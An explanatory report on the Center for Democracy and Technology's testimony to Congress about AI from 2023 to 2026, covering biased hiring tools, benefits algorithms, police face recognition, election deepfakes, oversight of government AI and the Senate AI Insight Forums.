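# The Center for Democracy and Technology's testimony to Congress on artificial intelligence

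## CDT and its first AI testimony: hiring and public benefits, March 2023

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), founded in 1994, is a nonprofit organisation in Washington that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology. It describes itself as nonpartisan. According to its *2023 Annual Report* (2024), it has a staff of almost 50, who file court briefs, comment on draft regulations, help write internet standards and advise legislators. In 2023 it set up an AI Governance Lab to press AI companies for better practices and give policymakers technical advice. Its chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, is a former chief counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee.

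CDT's *Financials* page lists US income of $10.5 million for 2024, with 56% from foundations, 24% from corporations and 10% from fundraising events. Some of the event income may also be corporate, since CDT sells sponsorships. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Democracy and Technology* page lists general-support grants of $750,000 in 2023 and $1.2 million in 2025. Among technology companies, Google and Meta each gave at least $500,000; Amazon, Apple and Microsoft each gave at least $100,000; OpenAI gave at least $50,000; and Anthropic gave at least $10,000. CDT states that donors have no influence over its work. Its accounts don't show whether this is true, but the March 2023 testimony was hardly deferential, since one of Givens's main examples of a failed hiring tool came from Amazon.

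CDT has advised Congress on AI at committee hearings and through the Senate's AI Insight Forums. At a hearing, witnesses file written testimony, speak for a few minutes and answer questions in public, and the government prints a transcript. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer convened the forums, nine closed discussions between senators and invited experts, in autumn 2023. The public can read the short statements that participants submitted, including *Statement of Samir Jain* (2023) by CDT's vice president of policy, but not the discussions that followed.

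CDT's main appearances, including two on privacy and one on children's safety that touched on AI, were these:

| Date | Body | Witness | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | House Energy and Commerce | Alexandra Reeve Givens | Federal privacy law |
| 8 March 2023 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Givens | Risks and opportunities of AI |
| 13 June 2023 | Senate Judiciary | Givens | AI and human rights |
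| 24 October 2023 | AI Insight Forum | Givens | Innovation |
| 8 November 2023 | AI Insight Forum | Samir Jain | Privacy and liability |
| 17 April 2024 | House Energy and Commerce | Jain | Privacy and children online |
| 22 May 2024 | House Homeland Security | Jake Laperruque | AI in homeland security |
| 2 December 2025 | House Energy and Commerce | Kate Ruane | Child-safety bills, some on AI chatbots |
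| 14 January 2026 | House Education and Workforce | Givens | AI at work and in schools |

### The hearing of 8 March 2023

Givens gave her first testimony devoted to AI three months after the release of ChatGPT, before a Senate committee that oversees how the federal government buys and runs technology. She testified alongside Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, and Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute that does much of its work for the Defense Department.

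The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' official record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), shows that the session began with a dispute over a witness. Late in the preparations, Republicans had asked for the psychologist Jordan Peterson to testify by video, but the Democratic chairman, Gary Peters of Michigan, insisted that witnesses appear in person. Ron Johnson, the acting senior Republican, read out parts of Peterson's statement and announced that no Republicans would attend. Every question after that came from a Democrat or from the independent Kyrsten Sinema. Most invited Givens to elaborate and none challenged her evidence, so the transcript gives little indication of how well her case would have withstood hostile questioning.

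*Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) covered automated decisions about public benefits and about jobs, housing and credit, but not policing. It used employment as the worked example for decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

### How a hiring tool goes wrong

Employers were already using software to screen résumés, analyse video interviews, and rate applicants' personalities from games and quizzes. Givens explained that developers build many of these tools by finding traits shared by the current employees a firm considers successful, then scoring applicants by how closely they resemble those employees. This method doesn't distinguish traits that make someone good at the job from traits that were merely common among people hired in the past. If a firm has mostly hired men, details that are more common on men's résumés will tend to raise an applicant's score.

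Amazon scrapped a résumé tool it was developing after finding that it marked down applicants whose résumés mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams. Another screening tool gave higher scores to applicants whose résumés included the name Jared and the word "lacrosse." Removing an applicant's sex from the data does not eliminate the bias, because other details can stand in for it. Venkatasubramanian described a hiring system that picked up these signals from details such as a degree from Smith College. When Peters asked whether larger datasets would help, he answered that more data with the same bias would make the problem worse. Developers have to examine where the data came from, how they train the model, and what it does in use, and even then some bias may remain.

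The Amazon case is good evidence of how a hiring tool can come to discriminate, but weaker evidence of harm, because the company caught the fault during development. Givens made this clear in her written testimony. But in her spoken statement she cited tools that "systematically downgraded women's resumes" among harms that "have already arisen", which suggests more than an abandoned project.

Her other main example concerned whether a tool measures anything useful. Two journalists, Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann, tested automated interview software for *MIT Technology Review* in 2021. In one test, the applicant answered an English interview in German, and the software still rated her a 73% personality match for the job. A psychologist working with the vendor explained that the algorithm had "pulled personality traits from her voice". Givens thought this explanation made things worse,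 since intonation varies with age, sex, nationality and disability, and a score based on it could discriminate illegally. This was a single test, and 73% means little without knowing what other applicants scored. But the vendor's explanation supports the main point, that an applicant could do well without giving an intelligible answer. Venkatasubramanian went further when Peters asked him about software that infers emotions from faces. He said that no science supports such inferences and that most claims for them are "completely bogus".

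### Four lessons from hiring

Givens drew four general lessons, and the one about scale matters most for her argument that AI needs separate attention. A faulty hiring tool can do more damage than a prejudiced recruiter in one office because it applies the same fault to every applicant. If many employers in a sector buy the tool, a person it marks down may be shut out of the whole sector. The tool also looks objective, which makes its errors harder to challenge.

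Employers who buy these tools can also be harmed. Few personnel departments have the means to test a vendor's product, so a firm may pay for software that picks the wrong people and then face a discrimination claim for using it. Some vendors publish accounts of their testing, but Givens thought these fell far short. She cited a critique by her colleague Matthew Scherer, who had found that an "explainability statement" from the interview company HireVue mostly failed to explain what its product did. In 2020, she had argued that the bias tests some vendors run for sex and race do not work for disability.

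Applicants often do not know that software has assessed them, and regulators and researchers know little more. If outsiders cannot examine hiring tools, nobody can say how often they go wrong, and a witness has to rely on leaks, journalists' experiments and occasional admissions by companies. Givens's examples therefore show that serious faults occur, but not how common they are. She could fairly reply that this is the reason to require disclosure.

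The last lesson concerns the difference between the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it on people. A tool may behave differently for each customer, so someone has to test it where it is in use, and keep testing it. Givens's reason was that AI tools learn and adapt as people use them. That is true of some systems, but many hiring models stay fixed between updates. Her conclusion still holds for those models, because each employer has different applicants and different jobs to fill. She did not say who should do the testing or pay for it, only that Congress needed "to work through pathways of responsibility". If the law leaves this open, the developer and deployer can blame each other, the developer by saying it never sees the customer's applicants and the deployer by saying it never sees the model.

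### Fraud detection and home care

Her evidence on public benefits was stronger, because much of it had been through the courts. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraudulent claims. It wrongly classified the applications of 20,000 to 40,000 people as fraudulent, partly because of errors in linking databases. The state garnished wages and took money from bank accounts, and some claimants went bankrupt. After seven years of litigation, Michigan announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, or $500 to $1,000 per person wrongly flagged if divided evenly. Nobody asked about the case, including Peters, who represents Michigan.

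MiDAS is an odd example of artificial intelligence, since the faults Givens described have little to do with machine learning. Ordinary software can link records wrongly. The errors were ruinous because officials acted on the system's output before anyone had checked it. Givens reported that advocates were asking for a rapid appeal to a human before the state takes any of a person's wages. She spoke throughout of "AI or automated systems", and the Michigan case shows why "automated systems" is needed, since a statute that covered only systems that learn from data might have missed one of the worst failures she reported.

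The Medicaid cases concerned people with disabilities who receive care at home. Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, can pay for this care, which allows them to live outside an institution. Several states had adopted algorithms to decide who qualified or how much help each person got. A 2020 CDT study reviewed court rulings from Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia. The courts had found violations of due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure when the government takes something away. The tools contained design errors, officials could not explain the results, and recipients had no adequate human review or appeal. Some people lost funding for care they needed to live independently.

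These rulings are the strongest evidence in the testimony because the state had the chance to contest the claims against it. But the due process clause binds governments, so a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software cannot use it to demand an explanation.

Givens also discussed identity checks. Several states had required benefit claimants to take a selfie, which software compared with their driving-licence photograph. The check failed for people with older phones or little practice at taking selfies, and some waited weeks for a human to confirm who they were. California suspended 1.4 million unemployment accounts one New Year's Eve and told the holders to verify their identity again. When Peters asked about biometric data, Givens added that it could be stolen, and that people cannot change their face after a breach as they can a password. She wanted agencies to offer another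 way to prove identity, protect the data, and consider whether better cybersecurity would stop organised fraud with less intrusion, but she did not ask for a ban.

### What Givens asked for

Some of Givens's requests needed no new law. Two federal documents already set out good practice. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023 on instructions from Congress, explains how organisations can find, measure and manage the risks of an AI system. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022 and Venkatasubramanian helped to write, lists protections people should have from automated systems. When Peters asked what a responsible system would look like, Givens went through NIST's list of qualities, which begins with validity and reliability and ends with the management of harmful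 bias. Both documents are voluntary and general, and a small firm choosing a résumé screener needs more specific guidance, so Givens wanted the agencies that know each sector, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for hiring, to write their own.

She also wanted agencies to enforce existing laws. A vendor that exaggerates what its product can do may be committing a deceptive trade practice. A tool with a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages a legally protected group whether or not anyone intended it, may break civil rights law. Agencies had begun to explain this to businesses, though the federal government withdrew its guidance on AI in employment in 2025. Enforcement usually starts with a complaint, however, and it follows from Givens's own account that people who do not know software rejected them have no reason to file one.

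That is why Givens made her most demanding request, mandatory impact assessments. Before using AI in a high-risk setting, a company would have to analyse and document how the system works, whom it could harm and what the company has done about those risks. Givens pointed to two bills. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and colleagues introduced in 2022, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to make large companies assess the automated systems they used in decisions about such things as jobs, housing and credit, and send the commission summaries. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act was mainly a privacy bill, but one clause would have required the largest holders of personal data to assess their riskier algorithms every year and give the results to the commission. That bill would also have required developers to evaluate an algorithm's design before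 deploying it.

Neither bill became law. The Hill reported that the privacy bill passed the House Energy and Commerce Committee almost unanimously in 2022 but never came to a vote of the full House. It had lapsed by the time Givens testified. She expected it to return within the year, but a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, did not arrive until April 2024. Congress did not pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022 or the version its sponsors reintroduced in September 2023.

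Givens called the assessments "not a solve-all". The assessment provisions set no level of accuracy or fairness that a tool had to reach, so their effect would have come from making companies look for problems and giving a regulator documents to review. A company can also fill in an assessment without learning much, as Scherer's criticism of HireVue's statement suggests. This makes Givens's request for better measurement important. She asked NIST to develop benchmarks and standard methods for testing AI systems, and the National Science Foundation to put more money into the work. Without agreed methods, each company picks its own test and a regulator cannot compare the results. Givens wanted the government to work on the methods while Congress considered the mandate. Waiting for good methods would have left people unprotected for years, but an early mandate risked producing assessments that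 nobody could judge.

Finally, Givens asked the government to set an example. In 2020, Congress had told the White House budget office to guide agencies on acquiring and using AI. Executive orders under Presidents Trump and Biden had added further requirements, including that agencies list the AI systems they use. When Sinema asked how well the government was doing, Givens said she saw "quite a lot of room for growth" and that, as far as she knew, both the guidance and the lists were unfinished. The budget office issued government-wide guidance in March 2024. Of Givens's requests, this call for the government to set an example best suited the committee, which had written some of the legislation and could press for results without passing anything new.

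### Givens and Matheny

Matheny worried about other dangers, namely new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of biological weapons. He made eight recommendations for national security agencies, including more spending on biodefence, better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, and possible rules for tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and how its owners use it. He told Senator Maggie Hassan that models able to write software could give many more people offensive cyber capabilities that until then only states had.

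Matheny and Givens agreed that NIST should develop tests and standards and that the government should use its buying power to demand safer products. Matheny also proposed that third parties audit suppliers for compliance.

Their answers differed when Peters closed by asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Givens declined to predict when it might come. She said advanced systems would raise many of the issues people already faced, "but simply supercharged", so the government had to get the fundamentals right first. Venkatasubramanian agreed more bluntly: "AGI does not keep me up at night." He expected rules written for present harms to adjust as the technology improved. Matheny said he did not know how near AGI was, and recommended steps that would be useful whether or not it was near, including third-party tests and control over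 the supply of computing hardware.

Givens's position is convincing for the harms she had described. A more capable model that screens résumés or checks benefit claims can still be biased, and the person it rejects will still need an explanation and an appeal. Her position applies less easily to Matheny's concerns, which were mostly about systems that work well for someone who means harm. In nearly all of Givens's examples, the system works badly and proper testing would reveal the fault. But assessing a hiring tool does not show who else can obtain a model that writes attack software, and the qualities that let a model pass every test for accuracy and bias could make it more dangerous.

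## Face recognition, election deepfakes and homeland security: the hearings of June 2023 and May 2024

On 13 June 2023, Givens appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on human rights, which Jon Ossoff of Georgia chaired. She covered two subjects she had left out of her first testimony on AI that March: police use of face recognition and the use of generative AI to mislead voters. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), the other witnesses were Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist at MIT, Geoffrey Cain of the Foundation for American Innovation, and Jennifer DeStefano, the victim of a scammer who had faked her daughter's kidnapping with an imitation of the girl's voice.

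Most of Givens's examples in March had been of systems that worked badly. She now argued that face recognition is dangerous when it fails and also poses a different danger when it works.

### Wrongful arrests and watched protests

In an ordinary investigation, police start with a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and software looks for similar faces in a database of police or driving-licence photographs. Police can also use live cameras to check everyone who walks past against a watchlist.

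Randal Reid (spelled "Randel" in Givens's text) spent six days in a Georgia jail because of a false face recognition match. Ossoff also raised the case of a constituent jailed for six days and called the tools "hardly foolproof", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the hearing, *U.S. Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023).

Givens traced such errors to several causes. Studies had found that most systems misidentify women and people of colour more often than men and white people. Many police forces, and the FBI, set the software to return several possible matches for every search, however weak the resemblance. Poor light, distance and camera angle make matches less reliable. Officers also alter or replace the pictures they search with. Some fill in missing parts of a face with computer graphics, and New York detectives once used a photograph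 of the actor Woody Harrelson because they thought the suspect looked like him.

Her evidence on the second danger, surveillance, was more mixed. She reported that police had texted Iranian protesters to tell them they had been seen at a demonstration. But the article she cited was about how Iran tracks protesters' phones, so the messages may not have involved face recognition. Her other Iranian example was an official plan to identify women without a hijab. A member of parliament had said that these women would get a warning by text and might then have their bank accounts blocked. Iranians need a biometric identity card to collect pensions and food rations or to open a bank account, which makes it easier for the state to carry out such threats.

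The American cases were more useful to a Senate committee. In 2020, police in several Florida cities used face recognition to identify and catalogue peaceful Black Lives Matter protesters. In Baltimore, during protests over the death of Freddie Gray, police used it to find people with outstanding warrants for unrelated offences and arrested them on the spot. Clearview AI, which says it has copied more than 20 billion photographs from the internet, had supplied face recognition tools to over 3,000 federal, state and local agencies.

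### Six rules for the police

Givens asked Congress for six rules. Police would need a warrant to use face recognition, based on probable cause that the person they wanted to identify had committed a crime, with exceptions for cases such as identifying victims. This would prevent them from cataloguing people at a protest, a place of worship or a clinic. They could use face recognition only for serious crimes, as wiretapping law has required for more than 50 years. Without that limit, police could use minor offences as an excuse to pursue people they disliked, and mistakes in minor cases also get the least scrutiny.

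Police would have to tell the people they arrested that they had used face recognition, so that defendants could look for errors. Police could not scan crowds indiscriminately, or arrest anyone based on a match alone, because accuracy varies so much with the picture and the settings. They could use only software that independent testers had tried in realistic conditions and found highly accurate, with no differences between demographic groups.

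The rule against relying on a match alone is fairly easy to satisfy. If a witness picks out the matched person's photograph, the officer has a second piece of evidence. But the software chose that person because of a resemblance to the culprit, and the same resemblance may have misled the witness. A stronger rule would require evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as proof that the suspect was in the area. The testing rule, by contrast, is too strict. Almost any large test will find some difference between groups, so a standard of "no variance" would exclude nearly every product unless Congress set a tolerance.

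In a footnote, Givens added that CDT supported a moratorium on police use while legislators worked out the restrictions. A moratorium gives police who want the technology a reason to help Congress finish the rules, since they can no longer keep using it while Congress does nothing.

### What "81 to 96 percent" measures

To support the ban on scanning crowds, Givens said that pilot programmes had "produced false positives of 81 to 96 percent". These figures, from 2019 press reports on British police trials, are the share of alerts that were wrong. A senator could easily have thought they meant that the software misidentified most of the people who walked past. The 81 percent figure comes from University of Essex researchers, who watched trials in London and could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct.

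An invented example shows how a system can make few mistakes per person and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Suppose 10,000 people pass a camera, 5 of them are on the watchlist, and the system catches 4. If it wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, it also produces about 10 false alerts. Of 14 alerts, 10 are wrong, or 71%, although 99.9% of innocent passers-by went unnoticed. The result depends heavily on how many wanted people are in the crowd, as well as on the software:

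| Wanted people among 10,000 | False-match rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% | 4 | about 10 | 71% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 40 | about 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 in 6,000 | 4 | about 1.7 | 29% |

Britain's National Physical Laboratory measured the false-match rate in the last row when it tested the newer system used by London's Metropolitan Police with a watchlist of 10,000 people. It published the result shortly before Givens testified, so her figures were already out of date. The force has since reported that in the year to September 2025 it scanned more than three million faces and received about 2,000 alerts, of which 10 (about 0.5%) were false. Eight of the 10 people wrongly matched were Black. The sample is too small to measure bias, but the result justifies looking for it.

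Searches of photographs have also improved. *Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024), by Givens's colleague, cited a 2019 NIST study in which some systems' error rates for Asian and African American faces were up to 100 times the rate for white men. In NIST's more recent tests, the leading algorithms fail to find the right person among 12 million good-quality photographs in fewer than 1% of searches. Those results are weak evidence of how the algorithms perform on a blurred still from a shop camera, or when the person is not in the database.

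Better accuracy therefore makes Givens's number out of date, but most of her rules still hold. She had said that crowd scanning would be "unacceptable dragnet surveillance" even if the errors fell, and the warrant rule and the serious-crime limit rest on the same objection. A more accurate system would have identified more of the Florida protesters. Requiring notice to defendants and other evidence also still makes sense, because police choose the picture and the settings. But the claim that live scanning is too unreliable for police to use has weakened. Opponents now have to argue that people should be able to walk down a street without the police checking who they are, even if the checks catch some wanted criminals.

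By the time of the hearing, more than a dozen states had limited police use of face recognition, but Congress had not. CDT had endorsed the Facial Recognition Act, a 2022 House bill that contained many of the same rules. The bill lapsed at the end of that year's session. Its sponsors reintroduced it in October 2023, and it lapsed again without a vote.

### Deepfakes and free speech

On elections, Givens worried mainly that AI would make old tricks easier. Operatives had already used automated phone calls with false information about postal voting to keep Black voters from the polls, and had sent misleading text messages about a Kansas ballot measure in 2022. Generative AI can write such messages in bulk, tailor them to each voter and remove the clumsy language that gives many scams away. It can also produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. A deepfake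 that appears just before polling day leaves little time for a correction. People who know that convincing fakes exist also have a reason to doubt genuine recordings.

She proposed cautious remedies because many people alter images for good reasons, such as parody, art and film-making. She praised the Content Authenticity Initiative, through which companies had developed a way for photographers to attach a lasting record of who took a picture, when and where, and how they edited it. News organisations can use these records to show that a picture is real. But she said a law requiring them would be "deeply problematic", because some people do not know about the tools or cannot afford them, some would be in danger if others could trace a picture to them, and some prefer not to use them. If platforms could not carry pictures without these records, lawful pictures would disappear.

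This is a good argument against a duty on everyone who posts a picture. It is weaker against a duty on AI companies to mark what their own products generate, because the mark need not identify the user. Givens did not consider this narrower rule separately. A determined forger could still evade it by using software that leaves no mark.

She did want to require developers of AI systems suited to high-risk uses to disclose how they built and tested them, and to share the results with an outside regulator, much as in the impact assessments she had proposed in March. She looked first to existing laws on fraud, harassment, defamation and campaigning to address deceptive content. Courts would have to decide when a developer shares the blame. A user who prompts a chatbot for a list of a private person's crimes and recklessly publishes it is in a different position from one who asks a medical question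 and gets dangerous advice that the system made up.

The rest of her plan was for government to help people recognise reliable information. She asked for more money for deepfake detection and supported a bill to create a task force on the problem. She also pointed out that just one in four official election websites used a .gov address, which only government bodies can register. Anyone can set up a convincing .com imitation. Moving the sites to .gov would be cheap and would raise no free-speech problem, but it would protect only voters who look for official information and notice the address, and it would do nothing about fake recordings of candidates.

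Senator Amy Klobuchar, with Josh Hawley and others, introduced a bill that went further. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have banned knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. According to the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, the bill exempted news, satire and parody, and let candidates ask a court to stop distribution.

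Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, took up the free-speech objection at a Senate Rules Committee hearing on 27 September 2023. In *AI and the Future of our Elections*, a statement published by TechFreedom, Cohn (2023) began by saying that the Constitution protects even false speech. He said that political speech has the strongest protection of all and that the use of AI "does not change that basic fact". He argued that fear of misuse should not lead Congress to "reflexively stifle innovation".

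Cohn and Givens agreed more than their organisations' reputations might suggest, since both thought broad restrictions would silence lawful speakers. But Cohn's argument about false speech addresses a bill aimed at people who knowingly deceive voters, while Givens's examples do not. Hers were of honest people whom a labelling law would catch by accident, such as a photographer without the right software. The bill also had a practical weakness, because a court order might come after most voters had seen a deepfake released in the last days of a campaign, when Givens thought deepfakes were most dangerous.

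The bill lapsed at the end of 2024. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters had received automated calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote, but the authorities identified and stopped the scheme. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that people have predicted a deepfake disaster at every election since 2018, but that deepfakes have not significantly harmed any election in that time. That favours Givens's modest measures over a ban, though a fake that changed a few hundred votes in a close local race could easily go unnoticed.

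### Laperruque's principles for government AI

CDT returned to face recognition on 22 May 2024, when Jake Laperruque, deputy director of its Security and Surveillance Project, testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The other three witnesses came from companies that sold inspection robots, cybersecurity and face verification. Laperruque argued that careless use of AI damages security as well as rights, because investigators who chase bad leads have less time for real threats. He proposed seven principles for government agencies:

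1. Train systems on accurate and representative data.
2. Have independent experts test them before purchase and regularly afterwards, in real conditions and with the settings that staff will use.
3. Use them only for the tasks and the kinds of data that their designers intended. Software that analyses social media, for instance, can misread slang and sarcasm.
4. Let only trained staff use them, and have people check the results.
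5. Make named officials responsible, with senior approval for the riskiest purchases and uses.
6. Protect constitutional rights with specific rules for each technology, and ban some uses outright, such as predicting whether a person will commit a crime.
7. Build permanent arrangements for transparency and oversight.

Training matters partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Vendors encourage this bias. Clearview AI, for example, had told police that they would "almost never get a false positive". In a footnote in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025), the printed record of the hearing, Laperruque explains that the FBI's system returns between 2 and 50 photographs for each search, and 20 if the officer does not choose a number. Unless the database holds several pictures of the same person,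 at least 19 of those 20 show someone innocent of the crime.

### Oversight of secret programmes

The first six principles are of limited use if nobody outside an agency can see whether it follows them, and national security agencies keep much of their work secret. Laperruque wanted Congress to create a bipartisan AI oversight board within the executive branch, whose members would have security clearances and access to every national security use of AI. The board would check compliance, publish what it could and recommend changes. His model was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes. In 2014, that board found the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had produced no meaningful benefit against terrorism, and Congress outlawed the programme the next year.

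The example is impressive, but the board wrote its report after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked the programme's existence. That makes it better evidence that such a board can judge a known programme than that it will expose a secret one. A board inside the executive branch also depends on the president. In January 2025, President Trump removed the privacy board's three Democratic members, leaving it without a quorum.

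Laperruque's other proposals relied less on a single institution. Agencies would have to review key documents for release, including impact assessments, legal analyses and studies of whether a system works, and publish a summary if they blacked out too much. Congress had imposed a similar duty in 2015 for important opinions of the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Each agency would also report every year which AI technologies it used, on what data and for what purposes, how many people they affected, and how many court cases included evidence obtained with them. He suggested that Congress make such measures a condition of new funding, which would give agencies a reason to comply before they bought the systems.

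Members questioned Laperruque more than the senators had questioned Givens in March 2023, though they were mostly interested in cyberattacks, jobs and elections. Michael Guest, a Mississippi Republican, asked how AI could identify people who crossed the south-west border. Laperruque replied that a close, well-lit photograph taken during processing gives far better results than one taken at a distance or at night. This was correct but left out CDT's other argument, that reliable identification makes surveillance easier. When Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, asked which uses needed stricter rules, he named systems that help decide whom to investigate, watch or arrest. Her colleague Tom Suozzi asked what worried him most, and he listed checks that ran from buying a system to reviewing its results, which Suozzi said sounded like an "awfully big effort".

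The committee's Republican chairman, Mark Green, invited Ajay Amlani of the face-verification company iProov to respond to the criticism of face recognition. Amlani replied that people had grown comfortable with unlocking their phones by face. But a phone verifies a consenting owner against one stored face, while a police search uses recognition to compare a stranger with millions. Amlani had told the committee earlier that verification and recognition were very different.

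Laperruque gave his best evidence for more transparency in written answers after the hearing. He had found gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's public list of its AI systems. For Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the list mentioned face recognition only in the agency's criminal investigations branch, although journalists had reported its use in general immigration enforcement. For Customs and Border Protection, it covered checks on people entering and leaving the country but not use by Border Patrol agents in the field. The list also included software that searches the contents of mobile phones. Border officers copy data from up to 10,000 phones a year into a database that 2,700 staff can consult, and keep it for 15 years. Laperruque asked whether the department ran the software on that database, which the public list did not make clear.

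### White House guidance since 2024

Laperruque had more praise for the White House budget office's memorandum M-24-10, issued that March. It required agencies to assess and test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to stop using a system if they could not reduce its risks to an acceptable level. He wanted it to be the minimum for a coming memorandum on national security, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. The new memorandum did not satisfy everyone who shared CDT's concerns. In later testimony, Guariglia (2026), a policy analyst at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, cited his own 2024 article complaining that national security agencies were making AI "even less transparent and accountable".

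In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which put more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. Agencies must still test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff and offer people a way to appeal, and they had a year to comply. But the new memorandum dropped separate requirements to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination and, where practicable, to let people opt out in favour of a human. Agencies can also waive the remaining safeguards in particular cases. The administration needed only a memorandum to make these changes. Laperruque had warned the committee that agencies can roll back limits they set for themselves, and had asked Congress to put the most important ones into law. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

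## The Senate AI Insight Forums and the case for a privacy law, 2023 to 2024

While committees examined particular uses of AI, Schumer and three other senators, one Democrat and two Republicans, explored what a broader AI law might contain. Their Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group ran the AI Insight Forums on subjects including innovation, work, elections, privacy and national security. More than 150 experts took part, and senators moderated.

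Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Sam Altman attended the first forum, along with the heads of trade unions and civil rights groups. Fifteen of the 31 participants worked for technology companies, according to the group's own list. The forum on innovation, where Givens spoke on 24 October, was more mixed. Eight of its 21 participants were business executives or investors, and the others included the president of the civil rights organisation NAACP and Venkatasubramanian, who had testified with Givens in March.

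### Closed doors

The senators wanted "unvarnished" discussion, in which experts would challenge each other's views. Meeting in private could encourage this, since a chief executive who admits a weakness in public may see it reported in the news or quoted in court. But outsiders can see only the prepared statements, which gained least from privacy, so they can't tell whether or how any executive answered Givens.

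Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected the objections in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy said Schumer was wrong to hold critical meetings in private. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums "a stalling tactic". Congress passed no general AI law afterwards, but it had passed none before, so the outcome is weak evidence that the forums were meant to stall.

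CDT took a milder line in a letter that it and 86 other public interest groups sent to Congress on 17 October 2023. The letter, which appears in full in Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023), welcomed the "inclusion of some key civil society representatives" in the first forum and did not object to its being held behind closed doors. It asked legislators to work closely with civil society groups and with the communities AI affects most. The harms it cited included biased hiring tools, wrongful arrests, faked audio used for extortion, and the energy and water that large models consume.

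Opening the forums to the public would not necessarily have changed who spoke. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six public hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and concluded that the technology industry dominated them. In the text, Leach counts ten of 16 participants as industry, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them wholly in the technology industry and three partly. Industry's share is therefore 38%, or 52% if it includes the three, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is mainly an academic. Leach classes none of the witnesses as a current representative of civil society.

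Leach also argues that senators adopted the industry's ideas. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the second, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification. Leach also cites Senator Cory Booker and an Nvidia executive, who both said that the genie was out of the bottle. This example is weaker because Booker said it two hearings before the executive did, and some of these ideas were already widespread.

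### Would rules slow innovation?

At the innovation forum, Givens disputed the idea that regulation and innovation are opposed. In *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), she argued that people deciding whether to use AI need reason to trust it. She repeated her point from March about employers who cannot judge a hiring tool and added that someone choosing a chatbot must rely on the company's own claims about accuracy and privacy.

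Economists have described the same problem in the market for used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and honest sellers leave the market. A common minimum standard can then increase sales, because buyers no longer have to assume that a car is bad.

Givens made five requests:

1. Require audits or impact assessments from the companies that design AI systems and those that deploy them, and repeat the assessments while a system is in use.
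2. Set basic protections for civil rights, privacy and data security, preferably through a comprehensive privacy law but otherwise in any AI bill.
3. Have committees write laws for particular high-risk uses, such as fraud with deepfakes.
4. Make the federal government a model user of AI. Givens thought this would distinguish the United States from China better than anything else.
5. Pay for research into ways to test AI systems, explain their results and reduce bias.

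She warned Congress not to let companies "simply self-certify compliance with a vague set of standards". Her own argument depends on this warning, because if a company can declare that it manages bias without meeting any particular test, careful and careless companies will make the same declaration, and an employer choosing a hiring tool will learn nothing from it. The company may also use the declaration as a defence if someone sues.

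Others at the forums were more worried about regulation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who attended the same session as Givens, had published a manifesto earlier that month arguing that slowing AI would lead to deaths. Altman had told the Senate in May that new laws should not stop innovation by smaller companies and researchers. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress (2023) warned Schumer in a letter about the first forum that regulation could "stifle AI small businesses".

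Neither side had much evidence. The argument about small companies is plausible, because an assessment costs a start-up a larger share of its income than it costs Google. Givens answered it only by proposing that research money help companies of all sizes. After the forums, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation cited Europe as a warning, saying strict regulation had left its policymakers worried about catching up. But the European Union's AI Act had not yet taken effect, so it could hardly have caused Europe to fall behind.

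Givens gave no figures showing that mistrust was holding back adoption. Leach cites a later McKinsey survey in which about 78% of businesses used AI for at least one purpose, so the lack of a federal law evidently did not stop most of them. Businesses might still have avoided riskier uses, which that figure does not measure.

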